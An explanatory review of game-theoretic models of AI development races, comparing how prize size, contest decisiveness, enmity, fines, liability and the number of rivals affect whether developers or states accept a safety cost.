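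*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build an AI far more capable than people. Uncertainty about whether such an AI is possible at all has a similar effect in this model. A state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which slows it down. If two equally capable states choose differently, the pausing state has an 18 percent chance of winning at the paper's lower level of uncertainty and a 32 percent chance when uncertainty is twice as high.

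The effect on the decision to pause is even larger. In the version where the loser gets nothing, a state facing an equally capable rival that is racing should pause only if it considers catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this to 2.2 times. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent, but they show how confidence that a technology is within reach can discourage caution even if the prize and the danger stay the same.

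### Why more decisive races are usually more dangerous

So far the rival's safety has been fixed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let both sides choose. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability, drawn at random from a known range, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so every bit of safety costs an equal bit of performance. The difference in performance then determines each state's chance of winning through Hirshleifer's logistic formula. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call its decisiveness m, but since it multiplies a difference, its values are not comparable with the exponents in the ratio form.)

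The winner deploys the technology. If its safety level is 0.95, deployment has a 95 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 minus a quantity called enmity. Enmity is the same as the stakes above, V − L, with the prize V set at 1.

Decisiveness affects whether a state gains by reducing safety. Suppose two states are evenly matched, both start at full safety, and enmity is 0.9. Each has an average payoff of 0.55. If one lowers its safety to 0.95 when decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50 to 51.2 percent. The added risk of disaster outweighs this gain, so its average payoff falls to 0.54. When decisiveness is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 62 percent and its average payoff to 0.63. The rival has the same incentive, so both reduce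 safety.

The size of this effect depends on what the states know, and Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for three cases. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows its own but not its rival's. They prove that in both of these cases the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness, except where decisiveness is so low that both states choose full safety and the risk is zero.

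In the third case, where both capabilities are public, the proof is weaker. It shows only that risk is higher when the better performer is certain to win than when the result is pure chance. Between these extremes, in simulations using values the paper considers reasonable, risk rises sharply with decisiveness and then falls slightly once decisiveness passes about 20. The paper's main claim therefore includes the word "usually".

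Public information can reduce or increase the danger, depending on the gap it reveals. States that discover a wide gap between them have little reason to cut safety, since the laggard can't catch up and the leader doesn't need to worry, but states that discover they are close have a strong reason to cut it. The earlier model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman covers the extreme case, in which any lead wins. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 units of capability ahead chooses full safety. If its lead is only 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times in ten.

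Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low, because the calming effect is then stronger. The alarming effect can be stronger when decisiveness is high, and in the paper's main simulation the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. The switch occurs because close rivals with public information restore safety quickly as the contest becomes noisier. States that cannot see each other's capabilities respond less, since they were never sure they were close. Knowing nobody's capability, including one's own, is never riskier than knowing only one's own.

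Published test scores might therefore lead an AI developer to stop cutting corners if it is a distant competitor, but to start if it is a close one. Secrecy can also be dangerous. The paper gives the example of the 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

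In the model, safety falls further if the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by running its own dangerous tests. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so it gains less by being careful. This holds whatever the states know about each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, but suggest judging it by how certain the competitors are about what remains to be done. Decisiveness should be low when researchers are searching widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. Their main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States was certain enough to forecast how long the work would take. Spending rose to 0.4 percent of national output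 by 1944, and the first test went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

The sequence fits the model, but it is weak evidence for decisiveness in particular. The United States also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it much more to lose if Germany won. Growing fear of defeat could have caused the same haste even if the physics had remained just as uncertain.

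Gan's model of AI laboratories gives a similar result under different assumptions. In its baseline, three laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a pessimistic published scenario. Halving k reduces the research share to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. Doubling k raises the research share to 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the risk to 81 percent. The safety share stays at 5 percent throughout, so the added risk comes entirely from speed.

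Decisiveness and stakes also reinforce each other. In all three cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, greater enmity either lowers safety or leaves it unchanged. Their simulations with public information show that even modest enmity can bring the risk close to its maximum in a highly decisive race, while the risk rises more gradually in a noisy one.

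## When a larger prize makes the cost harder to bear, and when it makes no difference

Suppose two developers are equally capable, and one has already decided against accepting a 5 percent alignment tax. If the other accepts it, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 48.7 percent at m = 1, or to 37.5 percent at m = 10. A larger prize increases the expected loss from that drop. Whether this changes the developer's decision depends on how much it would lose by skipping the tax, and on whether that loss also grows with the prize.

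### A fine that stays the same

Suppose the loser of the contest gets nothing, and the developer's only reason to be safe is a $100 million fine that it is certain to pay if it skips the tax. At m = 1, skipping the tax is worth about 1.3 percent of the prize. If the prize is $1 billion, that is $13 million, which is less than the fine, so the developer stays safe. At $7.8 billion the gain equals the fine, and with any larger prize the developer gains more by skipping the tax and paying the fine. At m = 10, the fine stops deterring the developer once the prize exceeds about $0.8 billion.

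The argument about rising stakes holds here as its proponents state it. A larger prize alone turns a careful developer into a careless one, even though the tax and the fine stay the same. Changing the other assumptions moves the limits but doesn't remove them. If the loser gets 80 percent as much as the winner, only a fifth of the prize is at stake, so the limits rise fivefold to $39 billion and $4 billion. If the loser gets nothing and regulators catch only one offender in ten, the limits fall to $780 million and $80 million.

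PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill with fines of about this size. It would charge developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation could cost up to $90 million over 30 days. With a 5 percent tax and nothing for the loser, a $90 million fine would deter violations for prizes of up to $7 billion at m = 1 and $0.7 billion at m = 10. The bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, and they are presumably competing for much more than that. The fine doesn't depend on how much the developer stands to win, but it does grow with time. A full year at $3 million a day comes to $1.1 billion, which would deter violations for prizes of up to $8.7 billion at m = 10.

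A fine set as a share of the prize would avoid the problem. It would have to be at least 1.3 percent at m = 1 and 12.5 percent at m = 10, whether the prize was $1 billion or $1 trillion. Publicity might have a similar effect. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, requires large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028 and to publish redacted summaries. If a bad audit drove away a tenth of a company's customers, the company would lose more in a larger market.

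### A disaster that destroys the prize

A fine leaves the prize intact, but a serious loss of control over a powerful AI system might not. Suppose that if an unsafe developer wins, there is a probability q of a shared disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. A developer that pays the tax carries no such risk if it wins. Its rival is unsafe, however, so losing is still dangerous. If p is the developer's chance of winning after paying the tax, its two options are worth:

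- paying the tax: pV + (1 − p)(1 − q)L
- skipping the tax: ½(1 − q)V + ½(1 − q)L

Suppose m = 10, the prize is $10 billion, the loser gets $8 billion and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. Paying the tax is worth $8.25 billion and skipping it is worth $8.10 billion, so the developer pays. If the prize and the loser's payoff are both ten times larger, the options are worth $82.5 billion and $81 billion, and the developer still pays. The lower chance of winning costs the developer ten times as much, but a disaster would also destroy ten times as much.

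Setting the two options equal gives the risk at which paying becomes worthwhile. The developer should pay if

q / (1 − q) ≥ ½ × (1 − L/V) × ((1 − t)^(−m) − 1).

The left side is the odds of disaster if an unsafe developer wins. The right side contains the tax, the decisiveness of the contest, and the loser's payoff as a share of the prize. The absolute size of the prize appears on neither side. Roussel and colleagues derive a more general condition for two states, which reduces to this one when the states are equally capable and each loses no more than the prize in a disaster.

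For a 5 percent tax, the lowest risk of disaster that makes paying worthwhile is:

| Decisiveness (m) | Loser gets 80% of the prize | Loser gets 50% | Loser gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 14.4% | 25.1% |
| 50 | 54.5% | 75.0% | 85.7% |

A developer in a noisy contest with a good second prize should accept the tax to avoid a one-in-200 risk. In a highly decisive contest where the loser gets nothing, the same developer should run a risk of five in six rather than accept the tax. That choice maximizes the developer's own expected payoff, though others may object to it. Raising the contest's decisiveness, m, from 1 to 10 multiplies the risk needed to justify the tax by roughly ten. Cutting the loser's payoff from 80 percent of the prize to nothing multiplies it by four or five at these levels of decisiveness.

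A larger prize still makes the tax harder to justify if the loser's payoff doesn't grow in proportion. In the $10 billion example, doubling the prize while the loser's payoff stays at $8 billion raises the risk needed to justify the tax from 6.3 to 16.7 percent, so a developer facing a 10 percent risk would now skip the tax. However large the prize becomes, though, the required risk at m = 10 never exceeds 25.1 percent, the figure for a loser who gets nothing. With a fixed fine, by contrast, a large enough prize always makes skipping the tax worthwhile.

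We can only guess how this compares with real risks. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk, which would justify a 5 percent tax everywhere in the table's first two rows except where m is 10 and the loser gets nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which would be more than enough at m = 1, borderline at m = 10 with a good second prize, and far too low at m = 50. But the researchers weren't asked about the risk from a winner that skipped its safety work, which should be higher.

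The calculation also favors safety work by assuming that it removes all of the developer's own risk. If a 10 percent risk remains after the developer accepts the tax, then at m = 10 with nothing for the loser, the risk without safety work must reach 32.6 percent, instead of 25.1 percent, before the tax is worth accepting.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number also makes no difference in two other models. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms deciding when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. Each firm weighs the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits against the added risk of losing them all, so it makes no difference whether the profits are in millions or billions. In Gan's model, a laboratory has some value whether or not it wins, and multiplying both this value and the prize by the same number changes nothing. The risk of catastrophe depends on the prize's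 share of the two combined. Cutting that share from a half to a quarter lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent after all the laboratories have adjusted their speed.

A fine and a risk of disaster can reinforce each other. At m = 10, if the loser gets nothing, a 20 percent risk of disaster is not quite enough to make the developer accept the tax, but it removes most of the gain from skipping it. With that risk, a $100 million fine is enough for prizes up to $3.9 billion, compared with $0.8 billion without it.

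### Disasters that cost more than the prize

The analysis so far assumes that in a disaster the developer loses only what it could have won. The people who run the company might also lose their lives, and most of them would count that as a separate loss. Roussel and colleagues allow for this by adding a further loss from disaster, measured in multiples of the prize. If this added loss is nine times the prize, the required risk falls from 25.1 to 3.2 percent when m = 10 and the loser gets nothing.

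But there is no reason for the value of a life to rise with the size of the AI market. Suppose a company's leaders treat the extra loss as equivalent to $90 billion. That is nine times a $10 billion prize, but less than a tenth of a $1 trillion prize.

| Prize | Extra loss in a disaster | Risk needed to justify the tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 billion | 3.2% |
| $100 billion | $90 billion | 15.0% |
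| $1 trillion | $90 billion | 23.5% |

Fear for one's own life therefore works partly like a fixed fine. For people willing to weigh that risk against a prize, the fear can be a strong deterrent when the prize is small and almost irrelevant when the prize is enormous. Many people wouldn't take the risk for any prize.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, presents a similar calculation for a side whose rival has agreed to pause. If both pause, nobody wins and nothing changes. If one side breaks the agreement, it either wins or causes doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is worth keeping once the risk that breaking it causes doom reaches 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The loser's payoff doesn't affect this result, because a side that pauses alongside its rival cannot lose to it. But a larger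 prize raises the threshold. If winning became nine times as valuable while doom stayed just as bad, the required risk would rise from 10 to 50 percent.

One commenter on the post points out that the wish to survive can be a reason for speed as well as for caution. A leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may believe that fast success would let them live for a very long time instead of dying in a few decades. For that person, a longer life is part of the prize, so the fear of death is a much weaker reason for caution.

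### Tan's suicide region

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to go first. It models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence as an option game, in which each state decides when to make an irreversible investment that its rival might make sooner. Let q be the risk that the first deployment ends in ruin, D the loss to each state from ruin, and I the cost of deploying. The argument has three steps.

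1. The state that deploys first expects (1 − q)V − qD − I.
2. The state that comes second expects (1 − q)L − qD. It suffers the same ruin even though it deployed nothing.
3. A state prefers to go first if the first amount is larger than the second. The cost of ruin, qD, is in both, so it cancels, leaving the condition (1 − q)(V − L) > I.

Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the loser gets nothing, deploying costs $10 billion, the risk of ruin is 50 percent, and ruin would cost each state $200 billion. The state that deploys first expects to lose $60 billion, and the other expects to lose $100 billion. Going first is better by $40 billion, so a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the system. If ruin would cost each state $2 trillion instead, the expected losses are $960 billion and $1 trillion, and going first is still better by $40 billion.

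Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state will deploy even though it expects a loss. The region widens as the potential disaster gets worse. If ruin would cost $200 billion, the region runs from $20 billion to $220 billion. If ruin would cost $2 trillion, the upper end rises to $2.02 trillion and the lower end stays at $20 billion. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. Ruin then counts against striking but not against waiting, so it doesn't cancel out when the state compares the two.

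All of this depends on the risk being the same in the first two steps, and Tan writes that a player's waiting has "no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". Yet the model also assumes that systems become safer with more research time, so waiting does reduce the risk if the second state would also wait for a while.

Suppose five years of research bring the risk down to 50 percent. By Tan's formula, a sixth year brings it down to 43.5 percent. A state that could count on its rival to wait that year would give up the $40 billion advantage of going first, but would reduce the chance of ruin by 6.5 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if ruin costs more than about $620 billion. So the size of the disaster does matter, and a worse disaster justifies waiting for a smaller reduction in risk. Tan's result describes the last days of a race, when an equally reckless rival is about to deploy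 anyway, much better than it describes the years before.

The result also concerns going first, which is a different choice from paying an alignment tax. A developer that pays the tax makes its own system safer, so the risk of disaster depends on who wins. The loss from a disaster then no longer cancels out, which is why the risk of one could justify the tax in the earlier calculations.

Even within the model, the size of the disaster cancels out but its probability does not, because ruin also destroys the prize. If the risk is 50 percent, a state goes first when the stakes exceed $20 billion, but if it is 90 percent, they must exceed $100 billion. This weakens Tan's prediction that "warning shots", meaning accidents short of total catastrophe, would fail to slow the race. An accident would make states slower to deploy if it convinced them that a disaster was much more likely, though not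 if it only showed them how bad one could be.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that a country can choose a slower strategy and that doing so produces a less risky system. In their model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised version of the earlier paper, attributes the difference to timing, since countries in the other model choose before the race begins. The assumption that restraint reduces risk seems at least as important.

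If a state thinks its rival is less careful than itself, the cost of a disaster gives it a reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. A state that believes its own system is 5 percentage points less likely to cause ruin expects to gain an extra $10 billion from going first when ruin costs $200 billion, and an extra $100 billion when it costs $2 trillion. The states most afraid of a disaster may therefore race hardest. Two rivals can each believe the other is less careful, though at most one can be right.

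### Harm to other people

None of these developers counts the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Gan explicitly leaves out catastrophe losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. Each laboratory considers only its own stake, so if three laboratories have equal stakes, each ignores two thirds of what the industry could lose.

In the earlier example with m = 10 and nothing for the loser, the developer accepts a 5 percent tax only if the risk of disaster is at least 25.1 percent. That threshold would fall to 3.2 percent if the developer also had to count harm to the public worth nine times the prize, and to 0.3 percent if the harm were worth 99 times the prize. If it doesn't count that harm, the threshold stays at 25.1 percent however dangerous the technology becomes for everyone else. The greater danger then makes refusing the tax much worse for other people, but it doesn't make the tax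 harder for the developer to bear.

The usual remedy is to make companies pay for the damage they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a company without the assets to compensate its victims fully, known in law as "judgment-proof", takes too little care. It examines whether leading AI developers would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover.

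Suppose skipping safety work creates a 5 percent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage to the public. If the developer could pay in full, its expected bill would be $25 billion. If it has only $20 billion, its expected bill is $1 billion, and would be the same for an accident ten times as bad. The developer might also lose its prize in bankruptcy, and that part of the deterrent grows with the stakes, but the rest works like a fixed fine.

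Tan proposes that a state or company put capital in escrow before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The 2025 paper's formula for the amount must be mistaken, since it gives zero when the loser gets nothing, which is when the incentive to go first is strongest. The same equations give a liability of D, or $200 billion in the example, to stop a state from deploying at an expected loss to itself. The 2026 version sets the amount at 2D, or $400 billion, so that the first state also takes account of its rival's losses, but this still leaves out losses to people outside the two states. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe, and sees the method as more useful for disasters that are severe but survivable.

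The other remedy in the 2026 paper is to share the prize, which directly reduces the stakes. With the same figures, guaranteeing the loser 48 percent of the total value would remove the incentive to deploy too early. That is nearly an equal split, so winning would bring little extra.

### When losing looks as bad as disaster

Some leaders may believe that a rival's victory would be as bad for them as a catastrophe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, represent this as an enmity of 1. They mention that enmity could be higher, meaning that a team would prefer disaster to defeat, but leave this possibility out of their model.

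An enmity of 1 corresponds to the last column of the earlier table, where the loser gets nothing. A leader with this much enmity needs a 25.1 percent risk of disaster to justify a 5 percent tax at m = 10. A larger prize has no further effect on this leader, because the loser's payoff is already zero and cannot fall any further as a share of the prize.

When the calculation is extended to leaders who prefer disaster to defeat, a larger prize can make them more willing to accept the tax. Suppose a leader values winning at $100 billion more than a disaster, and a rival's victory at $100 billion less than a disaster. The risk needed to justify the tax at m = 10 rises to 40.1 percent. If the prize then grows to $1 trillion and defeat stays just as bad, the required risk falls to 26.9 percent, even though the stakes have grown from $200 billion to $1.1 trillion. It falls because a disaster would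 now destroy something much more valuable.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to start a war to prevent that. A system powerful enough to defeat a major state would also be very dangerous to lose control of. Even a safe victory could undermine liberal democracy in the winning country, which makes the prize smaller than it looks.

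A leader who moves to the last column of the table because the technology is so powerful should also raise the estimated risk of disaster. At m = 10, the estimate must reach 25 percent to justify the tax, so a rise from 5 to 30 percent would be enough, but a rise from 5 to 20 percent would not. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect the risk to rise with the technology's power, but a leader who accepts all of them could still put the risk below 25 percent and skip the tax.

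## What happens when all rivals cut safety in response to one another

Each safety cut by one developer can give its rival a reason to cut further. Armstrong and colleagues worked out where this process stops. In their model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score always wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a shared disaster. The later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues has the same trade-off, but the highest score does not always win.

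### Two teams cutting safety in turn

Suppose two teams compete for a $10 billion prize and the loser gets nothing. Each team's capability could be anything from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this uncertainty was close to what AI researchers really faced, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

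If both teams choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and expects $5 billion. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.82, it wins 67 percent of the time. Even allowing for the risk of disaster, it expects $5.4 billion, while its rival, still at full safety, expects $3.3 billion. The rival then does best by lowering its own level to 0.70. The first team's best response is 0.62, the rival's is 0.57, and the cuts keep getting smaller until both teams reach 0.5.

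At a safety level of 0.5, neither team can gain by changing its own level while the other's stays the same, so they have reached a racing equilibrium. Because both teams cut safety equally, each still wins half the time, but half of all victories now end in disaster, and each team expects $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

The general formula comes from balancing what a small cut in safety gains against what it risks. Suppose a team cuts its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 divided by µ, the spread between the lowest and highest possible capability. Winning instead of losing is worth the enmity multiplied by the safety level, because the difference matters only if the winner's system works. But with n equal teams, the team had a one-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds a 0.01 risk of losing the whole prize. The gain and the loss are equal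 when

safety = µ / (enmity × n).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

### Stakes as enmity

Enmity is the stakes divided by the prize, (V − L)/V. Armstrong and colleagues set the prize at 1, so their model does not account for its absolute size. The table applies their formula to a spread of 1.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Enmity | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
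|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $8 billion | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| $20 billion | $16 billion | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| $16 billion | $8 billion | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | 0.6 | 17% | 67% |
| $100 billion | $8 billion | 0.92 | 46% | 78% |
| $100 billion | nothing | 1 | 50% | 80% |

Doubling both the winner's and the loser's payoffs changes nothing, even when every team can respond to every other. Raising only the winner's prize does make the race more dangerous, as expected from the argument about rising stakes, but only after enmity passes a threshold, which is 0.5 for two teams. Below that threshold, the stakes can grow a fair amount without either team cutting safety at all. The added danger is also limited. With two teams, a prize of $100 billion and a loser's payoff of $8 billion, even raising the prize to infinity would add only 4 percentage points to the risk.

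*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will donate part of the prize to good causes, which can lower enmity. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 pledge half of a $10 billion prize to causes that both value at 80 cents on the dollar. The winner now values the outcome at $9 billion, and the loser, who also cares about the donations, values it at $4 billion. Enmity falls to 0.56, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent. Each team expects the equivalent of $5.9 billion, more than twice what it expected without the pledge.

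That calculation assumes the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, which removes the fear of being the only one to donate. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Why a wider spread of capability makes safety more affordable

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, larger differences in capability make the race safer. If two teams are likely to be far apart anyway, cutting safety rarely changes who wins, so neither has much reason to do it. This contrasts with much of the worry about an alignment tax, which is that it opens a capability gap.

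The spread µ is the largest possible difference in capability between the teams, in units where full safety reduces a team's capability by 1. When µ is 0.5, full safety reduces capability by twice that difference. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Spread of capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
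|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The spread can double because the teams' skills become more varied, or because research halves the alignment tax of full safety while skills stay the same. For two uninformed teams with a spread of 1, halving the tax would remove the risk entirely. It would also exactly offset a doubling of enmity, since the formula contains only the ratio of spread to enmity. Enmity can't exceed 1 in this model, so there is a limit to how far the tax has to fall to keep up with the stakes.

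The result also implies that a tax of constant size does not always become harder to bear as AI improves. If better AI widens the differences between teams while the tax for full safety stays the same, safety becomes easier to maintain. It becomes harder to maintain when competitors converge, as they might if they all use the same published methods and chips.

The assumption that the highest score always wins is extreme. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' work on noisy contests, finds that a narrower spread also raises the risk when luck can decide the winner.

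### A lead as room for safety

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can use its lead to choose a higher safety level. Suppose the prize is $10 billion, the loser gets $4 billion, and the leader is 0.3 units ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a 50% chance of success, its rival has to drop below 0.2 to overtake it. At about 0.2, the rival would expect a fifth of $10 billion, or $2 billion. If it stays behind, it expects half of $4 billion, which is also $2 billion, so it has no reason to overtake.

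If the leader chose a higher safety level, its rival would gain by undercutting it. At a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.3 and expect $3 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for staying behind. The highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking this is its lead divided by the enmity, which here is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If the loser's payoff fell to nothing, enmity would rise to 1 and the same lead would support a safety level of only 0.3. The tax would be the same, but the leader would need a lead of 0.5 to stay as safe as before.

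One state's large lead may not make its rival act more safely. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Suppose the loser gets nothing, catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states acted alike. At the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 percent and comes entirely from the laggard. The paper calls this situation "Subversion".

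With the same payoffs but equal capabilities, the states could reach either of two equilibria. Pausing against a rival that races is justified only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as victory is good, but the threshold is 1.6 against a rival that pauses. Between these values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so and race otherwise. The same tax and stakes can therefore produce a 15 percent risk of catastrophe or none. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to 5.9 and 0.8.

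Emery and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which the race unfolds gradually, and a larger performance gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Perhaps a laggard that expects to lose everything is more willing to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research supports, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

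### More rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1, a spread of 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own system dangerous, while a small cut in safety still improves its chances by as much as before.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then cut safety much, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability spread of 1, five teams are still more dangerous than two, with a risk of 72 percent compared with 56 percent. With a spread of 5, five teams are safer, at 1.3 percent compared with 3.0 percent, because at least one is very likely to be strong. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge,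 since dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which slows arrival but lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

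Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size (apparently the number of firms, not sales) above which firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that firms stay in the race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

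To illustrate how crowding could have this effect, suppose the prize is $100 billion, the losers get nothing, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $60 billion.

| | Risk of catastrophe | Firm's expected share of the prize | Firm's expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two firms | 20% | $40 billion | $12 billion | +$28 billion |
| One of five firms | 35% | $13 billion | $21 billion | −$8 billion |
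| A firm that leaves the five-firm race | 33% | nothing | $19.8 billion | −$19.8 billion |

All five firms would be better off if nobody built the technology, but each does worse by leaving the race. This is close to Tan's "suicide region", where competitive pressure makes firms deploy despite an expected loss. The size of the prize doesn't cause the loss in this example, since doubling the prize to $200 billion while the risk stays at 35 percent would turn the $8 billion loss into a $5 billion gain. But a larger prize would probably also push firms to cut safety, which might cancel that gain.

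Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because they can then do more safety work alongside their research. Helping developers cover an alignment tax might therefore reduce the risk in a market with two developers but increase it in a crowded one.

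### What a month of delay costs a laboratory

Gan's model measures in months how much caution delays a laboratory. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to put into capability research, while always putting 5 percent into safety research. A more cautious laboratory therefore reaches the end of the period later, when more safety knowledge has built up.

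Gan calls the stakes, V − L, the prize. Every laboratory that survives keeps a value of L, and the winner's total value, V, is four times L. Suppose L is $100 billion, so V is $400 billion. Three evenly matched laboratories then each expect $200 billion if there is no catastrophe.

Consider one laboratory that delays its arrival by a month while the others carry on as before.

1. It receives its money a month later. Gan values this at 0.25 percent a month, or $0.5 billion.
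2. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, since k is 0.075. With $300 billion at stake, this costs $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of what it expected.
3. The delay reduces the danger, but only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total.

The delay therefore reduces the laboratory's expected value by 2.75 percent. Let g be the fall in cumulative hazard, the total danger built up over the period, if the whole industry took a month longer. A 1 percent fall in this hazard raises the chance of survival by about 1 percent of its current level. The laboratory alone achieves a fall of only g/3, so it accepts the delay if g is at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent.

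If a common rule delays all three laboratories by a month, no laboratory's chance of winning changes. The hazard falls by the full g, and the only cost is the 0.25 percent lost by receiving the money a month later. The laboratories as a group should accept any month of delay for which g is at least 0.25 percent, which is one thirty-third of what a laboratory acting alone would require.

Of the 8.3 percent, discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard that a laboratory doesn't count for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5. With N laboratories and a monthly discount rate of d, the general requirement is

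g ≥ Nd + k(N − 1) × (V − L)/(V + (N − 1)L).

The last fraction is the stakes as a share of the industry's total value. If V and L both grow tenfold, the fraction stays at one half and the requirement stays at 8.3 percent.

If V grows and L doesn't, the fraction rises towards 1, and the requirement approaches 15.8 percent. The race intensifies long before that point. When the winner's total value is ten times the loser's instead of four times, the laboratories already put 95 percent of their computing power into research and the other 5 percent into safety work, and the risk of catastrophe is 81 percent.

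### How fast the laboratories race

Delay is worth more when research is moving quickly, because each extra month gives safety research time to catch up before more dangerous systems arrive. The laboratories therefore speed up until a month of delay is worth just enough to stop them from going faster. Gan's main results are:

| Situation | Computing power used for research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
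|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
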